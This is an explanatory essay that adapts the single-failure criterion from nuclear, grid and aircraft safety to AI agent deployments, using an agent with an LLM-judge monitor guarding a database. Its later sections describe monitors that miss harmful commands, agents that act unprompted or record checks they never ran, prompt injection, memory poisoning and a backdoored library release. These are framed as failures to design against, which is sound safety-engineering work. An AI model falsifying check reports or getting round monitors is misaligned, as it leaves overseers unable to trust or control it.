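# A single-failure criterion for AI agent systems

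## What is a single-failure criterion?

A single-failure criterion requires a system to stay safe after any one of its components fails. Engineers design nuclear plants, power grids and aircraft to versions of it, and it might also suit a newer kind of system, the AI agent deployment. Such a deployment is built around a language model that can call tools, which means it issues commands that other software carries out, such as sending an email, running a program or changing a database record. Ordinary software around the model gives it instructions, stores its notes and holds its passwords. Operators usually add monitors, some of which are fixed rules and others language models, and they may ask a person to approve risky steps in advance. The deployment includes all of these parts, along with the permissions the operator has granted and the procedures people follow.

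Any of these parts can fail. The model can misread an instruction, a tool can return the wrong customer's record, a monitor can crash without anyone noticing, and a tired approver can accept an action they should have rejected. If the agent has permission to delete a company's production database, one such fault may be enough to lose it. Testing the model alone cannot show whether it is, because that depends on what the other parts do when the model errs. A rule about components requires the designer to assume that each part will fail at some time, name the unacceptable outcomes (such as the irreversible loss of that database), and show from the design that no single failure leads to any of them. An operator or regulator can check this before an accident, largely without knowing how likely each failure is.

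### The nuclear definition

Nuclear engineers have developed the idea furthest. The American version is in the 1971 *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50). It defines a single failure as an occurrence that results in the "loss of capability of a component to perform its intended safety functions", and adds that "Multiple failures resulting from a single occurrence are considered to be a single failure." If a burst pipe floods two motors in the same room, the analyst counts one failure and treats the loss of the motors as consequential failures. To meet the criterion, a fluid or electric system must keep its safety functions if any one active component (roughly, a part that must move or switch, such as a pump) fails while all the passive ones work, and also if any one passive component fails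 while all the active ones work.

The system must still perform its function, such as stopping the chain reaction or carrying heat away from the core. A pump may break as long as enough water still arrives.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose standards many national regulators follow, states its version of the criterion in Requirement 25 of *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, which requires designers to apply it to each "safety group" in the plant. In *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a review for Canada's nuclear regulator, Basic and Vrbanic (2015) point out that the standard uses "safety group" only in that requirement and doesn't define it. Using the IAEA's glossary, they conclude that a safety system performs one function, such as removing heat from the core, while a safety group includes all the equipment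 that must act in a particular accident. On that reading, a group could meet the criterion even if one of its systems failed completely, as long as others in the group could do that system's work.

### How the analysis runs

According to Basic and Vrbanic, a safety system usually has to cope simultaneously with the failures that the single failure causes, all identifiable but undetectable failures, and all failures and unwanted actions that cause the accident or result from it. The analyst builds up the case in order.

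The analysis starts with an initiating event, such as a break in the reactor's cooling circuit. The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* includes breaks as large as a complete rupture of the biggest pipe. Anything the break destroys, such as a cable torn loose by the jet of water, counts as part of the event. Under *Guide YVL B.1* (2019), issued by Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, the designer applies the failure criterion on top of this damage, so surviving the damage alone is not enough.

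Next the analyst assumes that every undetected failure, meaning a fault that no test or alarm would reveal, is already present. If no test programme covers a standby valve, the analyst treats it as stuck from the start. This gives designers a strong reason to make equipment testable, because the analyst assumes undetectable faults in addition to the single failure, but considers a fault that a routine test would catch only as the single failure itself. Criterion 21 of the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* requires that operators be able to test each channel of the protection system separately while the reactor runs, to find losses of redundancy that have already happened. The IAEA's standard likewise favours equipment whose failures are predictable and self-revealing.

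The analyst then adds the single failure and its consequences. *International Context Regarding Application Of Single Failure Criterion (SCF) For New Reactors* (Bašić and Vrbanić, 2016) reproduces the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association's rule, which requires the analyst to assume the worst single failure. The failure may be in any component of the safety function and may occur during the event or afterwards, at the least favourable time and with the plant in its least favourable configuration. If the remaining equipment still performs the function, the analyst restores the failed component and repeats the test with the next one on the list. *FTA* (Hellström, 2024), a paper from the Swedish regulator on the Finnish method of failure tolerance analysis, cites the requirement that analysts address every component that could affect the function, including auxiliary systems, and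 every way in which each could fail.

The list of single failures is long, but it grows only in proportion to the number of components in the plant. A plant with 50 components has 50 single failures to check, or a few times that if each component can fail in several ways. It has 1,225 possible pairs of failures, and about 10^15 combinations of all sizes. Checking only single failures lets a team finish the analysis and a reviewer repeat it, which is much of the criterion's practical appeal.

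### Unwanted action, and parts that only have to hold

A component can fail by acting when it shouldn't, as well as by doing nothing when needed. *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* includes such "spurious action" among the failure modes that analysts must consider. Regulators working through the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency explain in a common position that an unwanted start can place unnecessary demands on safety equipment, interfere with a safety system, or put the plant into a state that nobody has analysed. Under the American criteria, for example, designers must ensure that a fire-fighting system that goes off by accident does not significantly impair safety equipment, and that the protection system can handle an accidental withdrawal of control rods.

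A component can fail by not acting when needed or by acting when it shouldn't, and a design that protects against one failure can make the other more likely. Two valves on parallel pipes still allow flow if one sticks shut, but either can start an unwanted flow by opening on its own. Two valves in series on one pipe can each stop an unwanted flow, but either can also block a flow that the plant needs. Engineers often address both failures with voting. For example, three sensors measure the same pressure, and the reactor shuts down when any two read too high. If one sensor stops working, the other two can still trigger the shutdown, and a sensor that reads high by mistake cannot trigger it alone.

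Regulators are more lenient about passive components, such as pipes, tanks and cables, which only have to stay intact. The IAEA lets a designer leave out the failure of a passive component if the designer can justify with a high level of confidence that the failure is very unlikely and that the initiating event would not affect the component. In the United States, the designer has to assume passive failures in electric systems. For fluid systems, a footnote to the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* describes the conditions for considering them as "under development", and that wording was still in force in August 2026. Deciding which failures to consider therefore does involve a judgement about likelihood.

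### Redundancy and cut sets

The obvious way to meet the criterion is redundancy, which means having more than one component that can perform the same safety function. Suppose a plant has two pumps, A and B. Either can deliver all the water the core needs, but both draw electricity from one supply, P. A fault tree shows how the function could be lost. It starts from the unacceptable outcome and works down through AND gates, where all the events below must happen, and OR gates, where any one of them is enough.

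```
No water reaches the core  (AND)
|-- Pump A delivers nothing  (OR)
|     |-- pump A breaks
|     |-- supply P fails
|-- Pump B delivers nothing  (OR)
      |-- pump B breaks
      |-- supply P fails
```

In symbols, the water stops if (A or P) and (B or P), which simplifies to P or (A and B). Each term of the simplified expression is a cut set, a set of failures that together produce the unacceptable outcome. These two cut sets, {P} and {A, B}, are minimal because removing any failure from either one leaves a set that no longer produces that outcome. The set {A, P} is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal, because losing P alone is enough to stop the water.

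A design meets the single-failure criterion when no cut set has only one member once the analyst has assumed the initiating event and the undetected failures. The two pumps do not meet it, because of {P}. If each pump fails on one demand in 100 and the supply on one in 1,000, all independently, both pumps fail together on one demand in 10,000. The supply fails ten times as often, which limits how much the second pump helps. *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* prohibits a support system whose failure could disable redundant parts of a safety system together. STUK applies its failure criterion to the whole train, which is the safety system plus the cooling, power and controls it needs.

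Giving the pumps separate supplies, P1 for pump A and P2 for pump B, fixes the fault, though whether that is enough depends on what else the analyst has to assume.

| Design | Minimal cut sets | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, one supply | {P}, {A, B} | No |
| Two pumps, separate supplies | {A, B}, {A, P2}, {B, P1}, {P1, P2} | Yes |
| Separate supplies, with an undetected fault already in pump A | {B}, {P2} | No |
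| Separate supplies, but one cause C can stop both pumps | {C} and the four pairs | Only if C is left off the list |

Some regulators require more than this. A plant that just meets the criterion stops meeting it whenever a crew takes one pump apart for repair, so many countries limit how long the pump may stay out of service. In Finland, STUK's *Regulation on the Safety of a Nuclear Power Plant* (2018) requires the most important safety functions in an accident to survive the failure of any one component while any other component of the same function, or of a supporting system, is out for repair, maintenance or testing. The Finnish guide calls this the N+2 criterion, and the ordinary single-failure criterion N+1. A design satisfies N+2 if every minimal cut set has at least three members. Bašić and Vrbanić mention two usual designs, three trains that can each carry the full load or four that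 can each carry half. They add that the choice is partly economic, because with the extra train a long repair no longer forces the plant to cut power or shut down.

Finland requires N+2 only for some functions. N+1 is enough for functions that deal with milder disturbances, and STUK requires no single-failure analysis for some rare external events and combinations of failures.

### Common causes, and the rules that had to cover them

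The criterion's weak point is common-cause failure, the last row of the table, in which several components fail from one shared cause, such as a fire, a flood, a maintenance mistake repeated on every pump, or a flaw in their shared design. An older IAEA guide on the criterion, summarised by Bašić and Vrbanić, acknowledged that a plant can satisfy the rule with identical components and that a common cause would nullify the redundancy.

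The American definition counts multiple failures from a single occurrence as one, so read literally it might seem to cover this. But the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which contains the definition, still lists in its introduction four questions that need more work, among them "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements". In practice, analysts traced the physical consequences of one failure through the plant and largely left out the possibility that two apparently sound components would fail together because of how people had designed or maintained them. One clause even allows a shared part, since it requires two physically independent circuits to bring power from the grid but lets them share a switchyard.

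Engineers have two main defences, separation and diversity. Separation keeps redundant parts apart so that one fire or flood cannot reach them all. For STUK, this means putting them in different buildings or in dedicated compartments. Diversity means performing the same safety function by different means, so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all. The American criteria require two independent systems of different design principles to control the chain reaction, one of them using control rods. For the protection system, they require diversity only "to the extent practical". According to Hellström, redundancy deals with the single failure, separation with a hazard that spreads through space, and diversity with the common cause. An identical spare gives no protection against a flaw that it shares, and how much protection diversity gives has to be measured.

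American regulators went further after a failure at the Salem plant in New Jersey. In February 1983, both of the redundant breakers that should have shut the reactor down automatically failed to open, and operators had to shut it down by hand. An analyst applying the single-failure criterion would have assumed that one breaker failed and the other worked. In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.62, on reactors that fail to shut down when they should. It requires owners of pressurised-water reactors, for example, to install equipment diverse from the normal shutdown system to start the emergency supply of water to the steam generators and stop the turbine.

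A rule on station blackout, 10 CFR 50.63, followed in 1988. A single-failure analysis would assume the loss of the grid and one emergency generator, with another still running. The blackout rule requires the owner to show that the plant can withstand the loss of the grid and all emergency generators together for a specified time and recover. One way to do so is with an alternate power source, which the online federal regulations (eCFR) define partly by its "minimum potential for common mode failure". Finnish law includes a general principle that common-cause failures may have only minor effects on plant safety.

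Computers made common-cause failure a harder problem, since redundant channels may run the same program. According to an IAEA report on digital control systems, demonstrating the absence of such failure "remains a subject of discussion".

By design, the criterion does not protect against two independent failures, however likely they are, and it gives a failure that happens every year the same weight as one that happens once in a century. Basic and Vrbanic warn that adding pessimistic assumptions can lead to constraints on components that make them less reliable. Nuclear regulators therefore use the criterion as one requirement among several. They also require defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them, and the IAEA requires probabilistic analysis alongside single-failure analysis. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark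 Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal under which applicants could justify departures from the American criteria without a formal exemption.

### Power grids and aircraft

Grid operators call their version the N-1 rule. If a grid with N elements in service loses any one line, transformer or generator, the remaining elements must carry the new flows within their limits on current, voltage and stability. The rule is meant to prevent a cascade, in which the first loss overloads a second line and the loss of that line overloads a third. It applies to daily operation as well as design. After a loss, operators adjust generation and flows until the grid can withstand another, so it may survive several failures in a day if they are far enough apart. Planners also list specific events that the grid must withstand even though they disable several elements at once, such as the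 collapse of a tower that carries two circuits.

For large aircraft, the rule is 14 CFR 25.1309, which the US Federal Aviation Administration amended in 2024. No single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, typically one that would destroy the aircraft and kill many of the people on board. Such a condition must also be extremely improbable, which the agency's guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Because both requirements apply, a part whose failure alone would be catastrophic is unacceptable however reliable it is.

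The amended rule also deals with hidden faults. A nuclear analyst assumes that the undetectable fault is present, whereas an aircraft manufacturer must eliminate significant hidden faults as far as practical, or else shorten the time they can stay hidden. Stricter terms apply where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that adding further fault tolerance is impractical, that catastrophe would remain a remote possibility even with one fault already present, and that the chance of the hidden fault is no more than 1 in 1,000. The extra conditions are needed because once one of a pair has failed unseen, the failure of the other is enough to cause the outcome, as in the third row of the pump table.

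## What would the criterion say for a system of AI agents?

Engineers wrote the nuclear, grid and aircraft rules for machines whose parts have narrow jobs and a few known ways to fail, so an AI agent deployment needs its own wording. The version below is built from the engineering definitions, and no regulator has adopted it.

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its customer database. The agent writes commands, and an action gate checks each one before it runs, blocking it unless a monitor approves. The monitor is an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output or proposed action. A separate job copies the database every night. The unacceptable outcome is the irreversible loss of the production database.

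### Building the statement

Two reviewers should be able to agree on whether an unacceptable outcome has happened. "The agent misbehaves" is too vague for that, but "the irreversible loss of a database" is specific enough once the company has decided how much data counts and how long a restoration may take. Under that definition, a deletion doesn't count as an irreversible loss if the nightly backup survives, so the backup job is a safeguard and the analyst has to consider its failure too.

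The American nuclear definition of a failure as the loss of a safety function is too narrow for an agent, which usually has no such function and does its damage by acting. A definition for agents therefore has to include unwanted actions, as the IAEA's does.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) has a notation that can represent consequential failures. It divides a system into seven layers: physical equipment, sensing, data, decision logic, action, surroundings and timing. A failure path is an ordered list of layers, each paired with the way it fails, where each failure can spread to the next. If a corrupt record leads the agent to make a wrong decision and then issue a harmful command, the path has three entries, but all three count as one failure under the criterion.

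The copying job could have an undetected failure, such as writing empty files for a month without setting off an alarm. The analyst has to assume that the copy is useless unless the company regularly tests it by restoring it to a spare machine.

Put together, the criterion is that no failure of any one component, in any of its failure modes and with everything that follows from it, can lead to an unacceptable outcome, even with every undetected failure already present. As a formula:

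```
For every c in C and every m in M(c):   Reach(D[c → c_m]) ∩ U = ∅
```

C is the list of components, and M(c) is the list of ways in which component c can fail. D is the deployment, including the initiating event and any undetected failures. D[c → c_m] is the same deployment with c replaced by a version of c that fails in mode m. Reach(...) is the set of states the deployment can get into, by any sequence of steps its parts allow, and U is the set of unacceptable outcomes. The last three symbols mean that these two sets have nothing in common. The condition must also hold when nothing has failed, since a deployment that can lose the database while every part works is unsafe.

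The formula contains no probabilities, so a system violates it even if the sequence of events that could lead to disaster would occur only once in a million runs. Whether a system meets the criterion therefore depends heavily on what the analyst puts on the lists.

*Safety Cases* (2024), which proposes how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, comes close to this idea. It notes that it is hard to show that every system in a large population will always behave safely, since a rare input may make one of them act erratically. It therefore concentrates on "fault-tolerant safety properties", which individual systems can violate as long as other AI systems keep them in check. It compares this to a car with independent brakes on each wheel, which can still stop unless all the brakes fail together. This is more demanding than a single-failure criterion in one respect, because many AI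 systems would have to misbehave before an unacceptable outcome occurred. But the single-failure criterion also covers components that are not AI systems, such as a stolen password, a faulty tool or a careless approver.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies the same engineering tradition to testing. Radpour objects that safety benchmarks often score an agent in isolation, which implicitly treats it as a single point of failure, and argues for measuring the joint reliability of the agent and the people who work with it.

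### How an AI component fails

Five failure modes cover most of what can go wrong with a model, a tool or a monitor:

- It stops, or answers too late to matter.
- It gives a wrong answer, such as judging a destructive command to be harmless.
- It acts when it should not, as when an agent sends an email nobody requested or a monitor halts a sound job.
- It reports falsely, for instance by recording a check that it never ran.
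- It is compromised, so an attacker controls it or it acts against its purpose, and it may do anything its permissions allow.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* lists a different five: corruption, delay, omission, replay and "coupling abuse". Delay and replay are easy to overlook. A veto is useless if it arrives after the command has run. In a replay, an old but genuine message arrives again, so yesterday's approval might release today's command. The list above treats delay as a stop and replay as a false report.

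An agent can also fail when each of its outputs looks plausible. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) gives examples of an agent choosing the wrong tool, trusting an out-of-date memory, skipping a validation step, retrying without limit or escalating too late. An analyst therefore has to apply the failure modes to whole sequences of actions as well as to single answers.

The monitor in the database example shows how much the mode matters. Suppose nobody has tested the nightly copy, so the analyst assumes that any deletion is permanent.

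| How the monitor fails | Agent proposes only sound commands | Agent proposes deleting the database |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | All work halts, database safe | Command blocked, database safe |
| It blocks commands it should allow | Some work halts, database safe | Command blocked, database safe |
| It wrongly approves a command | Database safe | Database lost |
| It records a check it never ran, and approves | Database safe, fault hidden | Database lost |
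| It is compromised, and can only approve or refuse | Database safe | Database lost |
| It is compromised, and holds a database password | Database lost | Database lost |

A crashed monitor is harmless to the database only because the gate waits for approval. If the company had set the gate to run every command unless the monitor objected, a crash would have the same effect as approving everything. Basic and Vrbanic note more generally that an assumption that is cautious for the design of one system can be incautious for another, even in the same event. When the gate waits for approval, a designer who assumes that a failed monitor goes silent is pessimistic about service but optimistic about safety.

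The last two rows differ only in the monitor's permissions. A monitor that can only approve or refuse can do damage only if it receives a bad proposal, whereas one with a database password can delete the data itself. Companies may give monitors broad access so that they can inspect and halt everything, but each extra permission adds to what an attacker could do by taking over the monitor.

A compromised component can also stop, err, act unprompted or report falsely, so a deployment that stays safe with a component compromised also stays safe in those four milder modes. An analyst can test compromise first and test the other four only for components whose compromise makes the deployment unsafe. For 12 components with five modes each, this could reduce 60 cases to 12.

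The other agents in a deployment may be unable to tell how an agent has failed. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) distinguish faulty agents, which follow the agreed procedure but give incorrect responses, from adversarial agents, which act arbitrarily and may send different information to different neighbours. They assume that reliable agents cannot tell the two apart. Their method tolerates up to F bad neighbours for each agent, which resembles a single-failure criterion when F is one. However, it protects the quality of the agents' answers, not the safety of their actions.

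### Stopping safely and continuing to work

A nuclear plant must keep cooling its core, but many AI deployments can simply stop, because a half-written report or an unsent email harms nobody. For these deployments, being stopped is a safe state, meaning they can remain in it without causing an unacceptable outcome.

The criterion requires only that the deployment stay safe, so a deployment that stops work after every small fault can still satisfy it. A company may also want work to continue after any single failure, but this separate requirement can conflict with the first. For example, setting the gate to open when the monitor is silent keeps the agent working but removes the protection. A second monitor that takes over from the first can meet both requirements, at a higher cost. Where an interruption would do serious harm, as in a service that sends out ambulances, the company should list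 loss of service as an unacceptable outcome, and stopping is then no longer a safe state.

Whether stopping is safe can also change within one task. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database. It has switched off the old one and copied half of the records when the monitor crashes and the gate blocks all further commands. New orders can't be saved. Stopping would have been safe before the agent switched off the old database, and would be safe again once the move was complete. So the analyst has to apply the single failure at every step of the task.

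Database engineers have long had ways to handle interrupted changes. They can keep the old database running until someone has checked the new one, or group commands into transactions that either finish or change nothing. They can also prepare a rollback that ordinary software can run without the agent or the monitor. Each gives the surviving components a safe state they can reach from the middle of the change.

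The Australian Energy Market Commission's *National Electricity Rules Chapter 4* (2021) distinguishes between satisfactory and secure operating states for the grid in the country's main electricity market. The grid is satisfactory if frequency, voltage and current are within limits now, and secure if it would also return to a satisfactory state after any event on a defined list. After a disturbance, the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the grid, must take all reasonable actions to make it secure again within 30 minutes. By these definitions, an AI deployment that has done no harm so far is only satisfactory, while the single-failure criterion requires it to be secure.

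AEMO's *Power System Security Guidelines* allow the grid to be satisfactory but not secure for up to five minutes during planned switching. The parties must acknowledge that it is insecure and have a plan to restore security even if a circuit breaker fails to close. A company could similarly let an agent change a live system while the criterion is briefly not met, with a time limit and a rehearsed rollback. The company should record this as a relaxation of the criterion.

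An attacker might try to trigger a stop at the worst moment. One method is prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document or web page acts as an instruction to the model that reads it. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) identifies a recurring gap in how developers specify when an agent should stop, defer or hand over, particularly when someone is interfering with it. It does not assume that defences against prompt injection will work when combined with procedures for graceful degradation. A stop command is therefore among the actions a component may take when it should not.

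### Two meanings of "credible"

Nobody can design for every imaginable failure, so engineers usually consider only credible ones, meaning those likely enough that the designer must assume them. People also call a criterion credible when an outsider has good reason to believe that a deployment meets it. These two meanings can conflict, because leaving awkward failures off the list of credible ones makes the criterion easier to meet but gives outsiders less reason to trust the result.

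Under the Australian grid rules, the list of credible failures can change with conditions. A credible contingency event is one that AEMO considers "reasonably possible in the surrounding circumstances", such as the loss of one generating unit or one major transmission line. The simultaneous failure of several generators, or of both circuits on a shared line of towers, is normally non-credible. AEMO need not keep the grid secure against such an event unless a separate panel has declared it a protected event.

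If abnormal conditions such as storms, lightning or bushfires make a non-credible event reasonably possible, AEMO must reclassify it as credible, notify the market and operate the grid so that it would survive the event. AEMC's *National Electricity Amendment (Enhancing operational resilience in relation to indistinct events) Rule* (2022) widened the definition of a contingency to include sudden, unplanned changes in output, consumption or power flow. It also requires AEMO to reverse a reclassification once the event is no longer reasonably possible, which was previously optional.

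AEMC (2022) traces the reform to the 2016 South Australian blackout. Tornadoes damaged transmission lines, wind generation fell sharply and the state lost its Heywood connection to Victoria. The energy regulator's review found that market bodies had very different interpretations of what the rules allowed AEMO to do in advance when abnormal conditions made an event more likely.

AEMO now uses detailed triggers for reclassifying events as credible. For lightning, a line is "probable" if both its circuits have tripped together once within three years and "proven" if they have done so twice. A proven line normally keeps that status until five years pass without another such trip. When lightning strikes within 20 kilometres of a line in either category, AEMO immediately treats the loss of both circuits as credible, and it cancels the reclassification 30 minutes after the last strike nearby. After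 any non-credible event happens, AEMO has to decide whether it could recur, and it reclassifies the event unless it has enough assurance that a recurrence is not reasonably possible. The guidelines also cover cyber attacks, for which AEMO considers official alerts and whether an attack could affect one organisation or a whole industry. AEMO publishes its reasons every six months, and its *Power system reclassification events* page lists a report from August 2026.

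A company running AI agents could do the same. It might normally treat the simultaneous failure of an agent and its monitor as non-credible, then reclassify it as credible when someone publishes an attack that works on the models behind both, or when a supplier updates those models. While the condition lasts, the company could withdraw the agent's permission to delete data or slow its work enough for people to check it. After a joint failure, the company would assume, as AEMO does, that the failure could recur until someone had found and fixed the cause. This depends on the company noticing the abnormal conditions, and a new attack on a language model is harder to detect than lightning.

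Nuclear fuel plants follow a rule that limits which failures a designer may count as unlikely. They must prevent a criticality accident, an unintended chain reaction that can expose workers to dangerous radiation. Under the double contingency principle, defined in eCFR's *§ 70.4 Definitions*, a design should require "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions" before such an accident is possible. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains what "unlikely", "independent" and "concurrent" mean.

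NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005) defines an unlikely change as one that engineers expect rarely or never in the life of the facility. Designers should not count an event that happens regularly as one of the two changes, although it can be part of one if the combination as a whole is unlikely. Two changes are independent if neither causes the other or makes it more likely, which generally rules out related actions by the same person or with the same equipment. They are concurrent if the effect of the first lasts until the second occurs, so quickly finding and fixing the first restores the protection.

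Having more than one safeguard is not enough to meet the criterion. The NRC rejects a transfer of uranium solution that relies only on two operators drawing separate samples. It accepts a transfer in which a laboratory analyses the two samples by different methods, a supervisor keeps the key to the pump, and a detector closes the valve if the concentration is too high.

Even in this field, designers cannot always meet the principle. *Guidelines for Preparing Criticality Safety Evaluations* (McKamy, Reynolds and Wilson, 2007), a standard for US Department of Energy facilities, explains that some processes do not allow control of two independent parameters. The industry standard behind the principle therefore recommends it but does not require it, and the department can approve exceptions.

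McKamy and colleagues also address the other meaning of "credible". They think numerical probabilities usually can't be justified because reliable data are scarce, so they rely on accepted engineering judgement. But they require the evaluation to be detailed and clear enough for a knowledgeable peer to assess independently.

That is hard to achieve for a claim that a language model will never propose deleting the database, since nobody can examine all its possible outputs. A reviewer can much more easily check that the agent's account has no permission to delete. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends turning operating procedures into permissions and independent gates that the agent cannot waive. Assuming the agent is compromised makes the criterion harder to meet but the result easier to believe, because the argument no longer depends on how the model behaves.

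### Is a model's ordinary error a failure?

A language model that works as built still makes mistakes at some rate. When the agent in the example proposes a destructive command, there may be no broken part to repair. The analyst has to decide whether to count the mistake as the single failure or as the initiating event. If it is the initiating event, the analyst then adds a single failure elsewhere.

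Counting the mistake as the single failure is simple. It treats the agent like any other component, and the designer needs only one working safeguard against each harmful mistake. But an agent that makes mistakes every week is unlike a component that fails once in a facility's lifetime. Under the NRC's guidance, a designer could not count such regular mistakes as one of the two unlikely changes. The American reactor definition also supports treating the mistake as the initiating event, because the agent has lost no safety function and its error creates a need for the safeguards, much as a pipe break creates a need for emergency cooling.

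If the monitor is the only safeguard, the minimal cut set is {agent errs, monitor misses the error}. If the agent's error counts as the single failure, the deployment passes, because the monitor is assumed to work. If the error counts as the initiating event, it has already happened, and the remaining cut set has only one member, {monitor misses the error}, so the deployment fails. To pass in that case, the deployment needs a second safeguard, which gives the original cut set at least three members.

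Treating an agent's errors as initiating events is a stricter rule than treating an error as the single failure. Under the stricter rule, the agent may err in every case. In one case, nothing else fails, which is the same as treating the agent's error as the single failure. In each of the others, one other component fails, and the agent may or may not err. If no unacceptable outcome is reachable in such a case, none is reachable when that component fails and the agent makes no errors, because removing possible errors cannot open a new route to one. Every deployment that passes the stricter rule therefore also passes the weaker one, but the deployment with a single monitor passes only the weaker one.

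As an invented example, suppose the agent issues 10,000 commands a day, one of which would destroy the database, and the monitor misses one such command in 100. The company would satisfy the weaker rule but still lose the database about every 100 days. If a second safeguard also failed one time in 100, independently of the monitor, the average interval would be 10,000 days, or about 27 years. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that this multiplication is invalid when safeguards strongly tend to fail together, so the real gain could be much smaller.

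The same reasoning causes a problem when applied to the monitor, because an LLM judge that works as built still misses some harmful commands. If the analyst treated all such misses as already present, no number of judges would satisfy the criterion, since they could all miss the same command without any of them failing. Only other kinds of barrier would count, such as a permission that the agent lacks. This would be consistent, but it would ignore the protection that judges do provide. Radpour argues that even an imperfect AI system can add substantial safety as a second layer of checking, especially where people lose concentration or become used to breaking rules, provided that its errors differ from theirs.

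One workable approach is to classify errors by the component's job. Mistakes by a component that proposes actions are initiating events, and misses by a component that has to stop harmful actions are failures. This fits the nuclear definition, because the monitor has a safety function to lose. But in the numerical example the monitor still misses a harmful action about every three months, so the company needs another safeguard that fails far less often, such as a regularly tested copy of the database that neither the agent nor the monitor can delete.

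## What counts as one component?

A tested copy of the database helps only if neither the agent nor the monitor can reach it. Drawing the copy as a separate box on a diagram does not guarantee that. An analyst who considers the failure of one component at a time needs a list of components, and the same deployment can pass or fail depending on how someone draws up that list. The list below covers most deployments.

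| Component | A failure to test |
|---|---|
| Model weights | A new version proposes destructive commands more often |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | It omits a limit, or contains a false statement |
| Orchestrating software | It repeats a command that has already run |
| Memory | A false note from one session misleads the agent in another |
| Tools and tool servers | A server runs a command on the wrong database |
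| Credentials | A thief uses a password directly and bypasses every check |
| Action gates | Commands arriving by a second route skip the gate |
| Monitors | A monitor approves a harmful command |
| Network boundary | A sealed test machine can reach the internet |
| Configuration | One edited setting turns off a check |
| Model provider | The provider changes or withdraws the model |
| Logs | Recording stops and nobody notices |
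| Backups | The files are empty or unreadable |
| People who approve or administer | An administrator gives a permission to the wrong account |

The provider has its own row because it can change a model that the operator hasn't touched. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users could not return to an earlier version.

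Memory has its own row because a fault in it can go undetected. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session, with nothing unusual to detect at either point. The analyst should therefore treat a corrupt memory as an undetected failure.

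Chu also divides agent systems into seven layers, with the model at the bottom and coordination between agents, outside suppliers and governance as the top three. Chu sorted 116 security papers by layer and by how slowly each attack works, and found that only 6.3% of the entries covered the two slowest kinds of attack on those top three layers. One person did the sorting, so the figure is rough. Still, a team that compiled its component list from published attacks would probably leave the same gap.

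### Drawing the boundary

Suppose a company runs five "agents" (a planner, a coder, a tester, a reviewer and a security checker) that are all the same model with different instructions. One bad update to the model could make all five fail, even though the reviewer and the security checker look like redundancy for the coder on a diagram with five boxes.

Researchers often count agents for purposes other than identifying independent safeguards. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They count "principals", meaning participants that others can address separately, and these may share one model. A planner, critic and verifier inside one principal count as one. This suits their aim of tracing how an attack passes from one participant to the next, but it gives a designer no reason to treat five principals as five independent safeguards.

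The opposite mistake is to list the whole platform as one component. The analyst then has to assume the platform is compromised and may do anything its permissions allow. Any deployment with enough permissions to cause the unacceptable outcome fails the test, however well its designers separated the parts, so the test no longer distinguishes good designs from bad ones.

A workable rule is to group parts that a single event could cause to fail or be compromised. The analyst lists possible events, such as a wrong edit, a stolen password, a supplier's update or the loss of a data centre, and notes which parts each one could affect in this way. The parts noted for each event form a common-cause group, which counts as one component in the test.

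These groups can overlap. Suppose one file configures the rule layer and the monitor, while one company hosts the monitor and the log. An error in the file can defeat both the rule layer and the monitor, and a break-in at the host can defeat both the monitor and the log. The monitor belongs to both groups, but neither event affects both the rule layer and the log. An analyst who merged all three into one component would test a failure that neither event can cause, and one who put the monitor in only one group would miss one of the two failures that can happen.

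Overlap makes the list of groups longer, but the analyst can shorten it. Let S(e) be the set of parts that event e can defeat. If S(e) lies entirely inside S(f), and the deployment stays safe with every part of S(f) compromised, it also stays safe after e, because compromised parts can do everything that faulty parts can, including work normally. The analyst therefore needs to test only the groups that don't lie inside a larger one. If one of those fails, the analyst tests the smaller groups inside it to find out which parts are responsible.

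Under this rule, the whole platform is one component only if a real event can disable all of it, such as the theft of a cloud account whose owner can delete everything. In that case the platform should fail the criterion, and redrawing the diagram won't change that. The company has to change the design, for example by keeping a copy of the data under a second account that nobody with access to the first one controls.

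The rule still requires judgement about which events are credible, and designers have an incentive to overlook events that would make several of their safeguards count as one component. A reviewer can counter this by counting parts as one component until the designer shows what separates them, such as different credentials, different machines and different people with the right to change their settings.

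Shared software is easy to miss in such a review. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an early 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library that many developers use to connect applications to language models. Attackers used a compromised dependency in the library's build process to publish a release with a back door that stole cloud credentials and other secrets. A company might buy its agent's model and its judge's model from different providers but call both through one such library. A single compromised release could then affect both.

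### The database example

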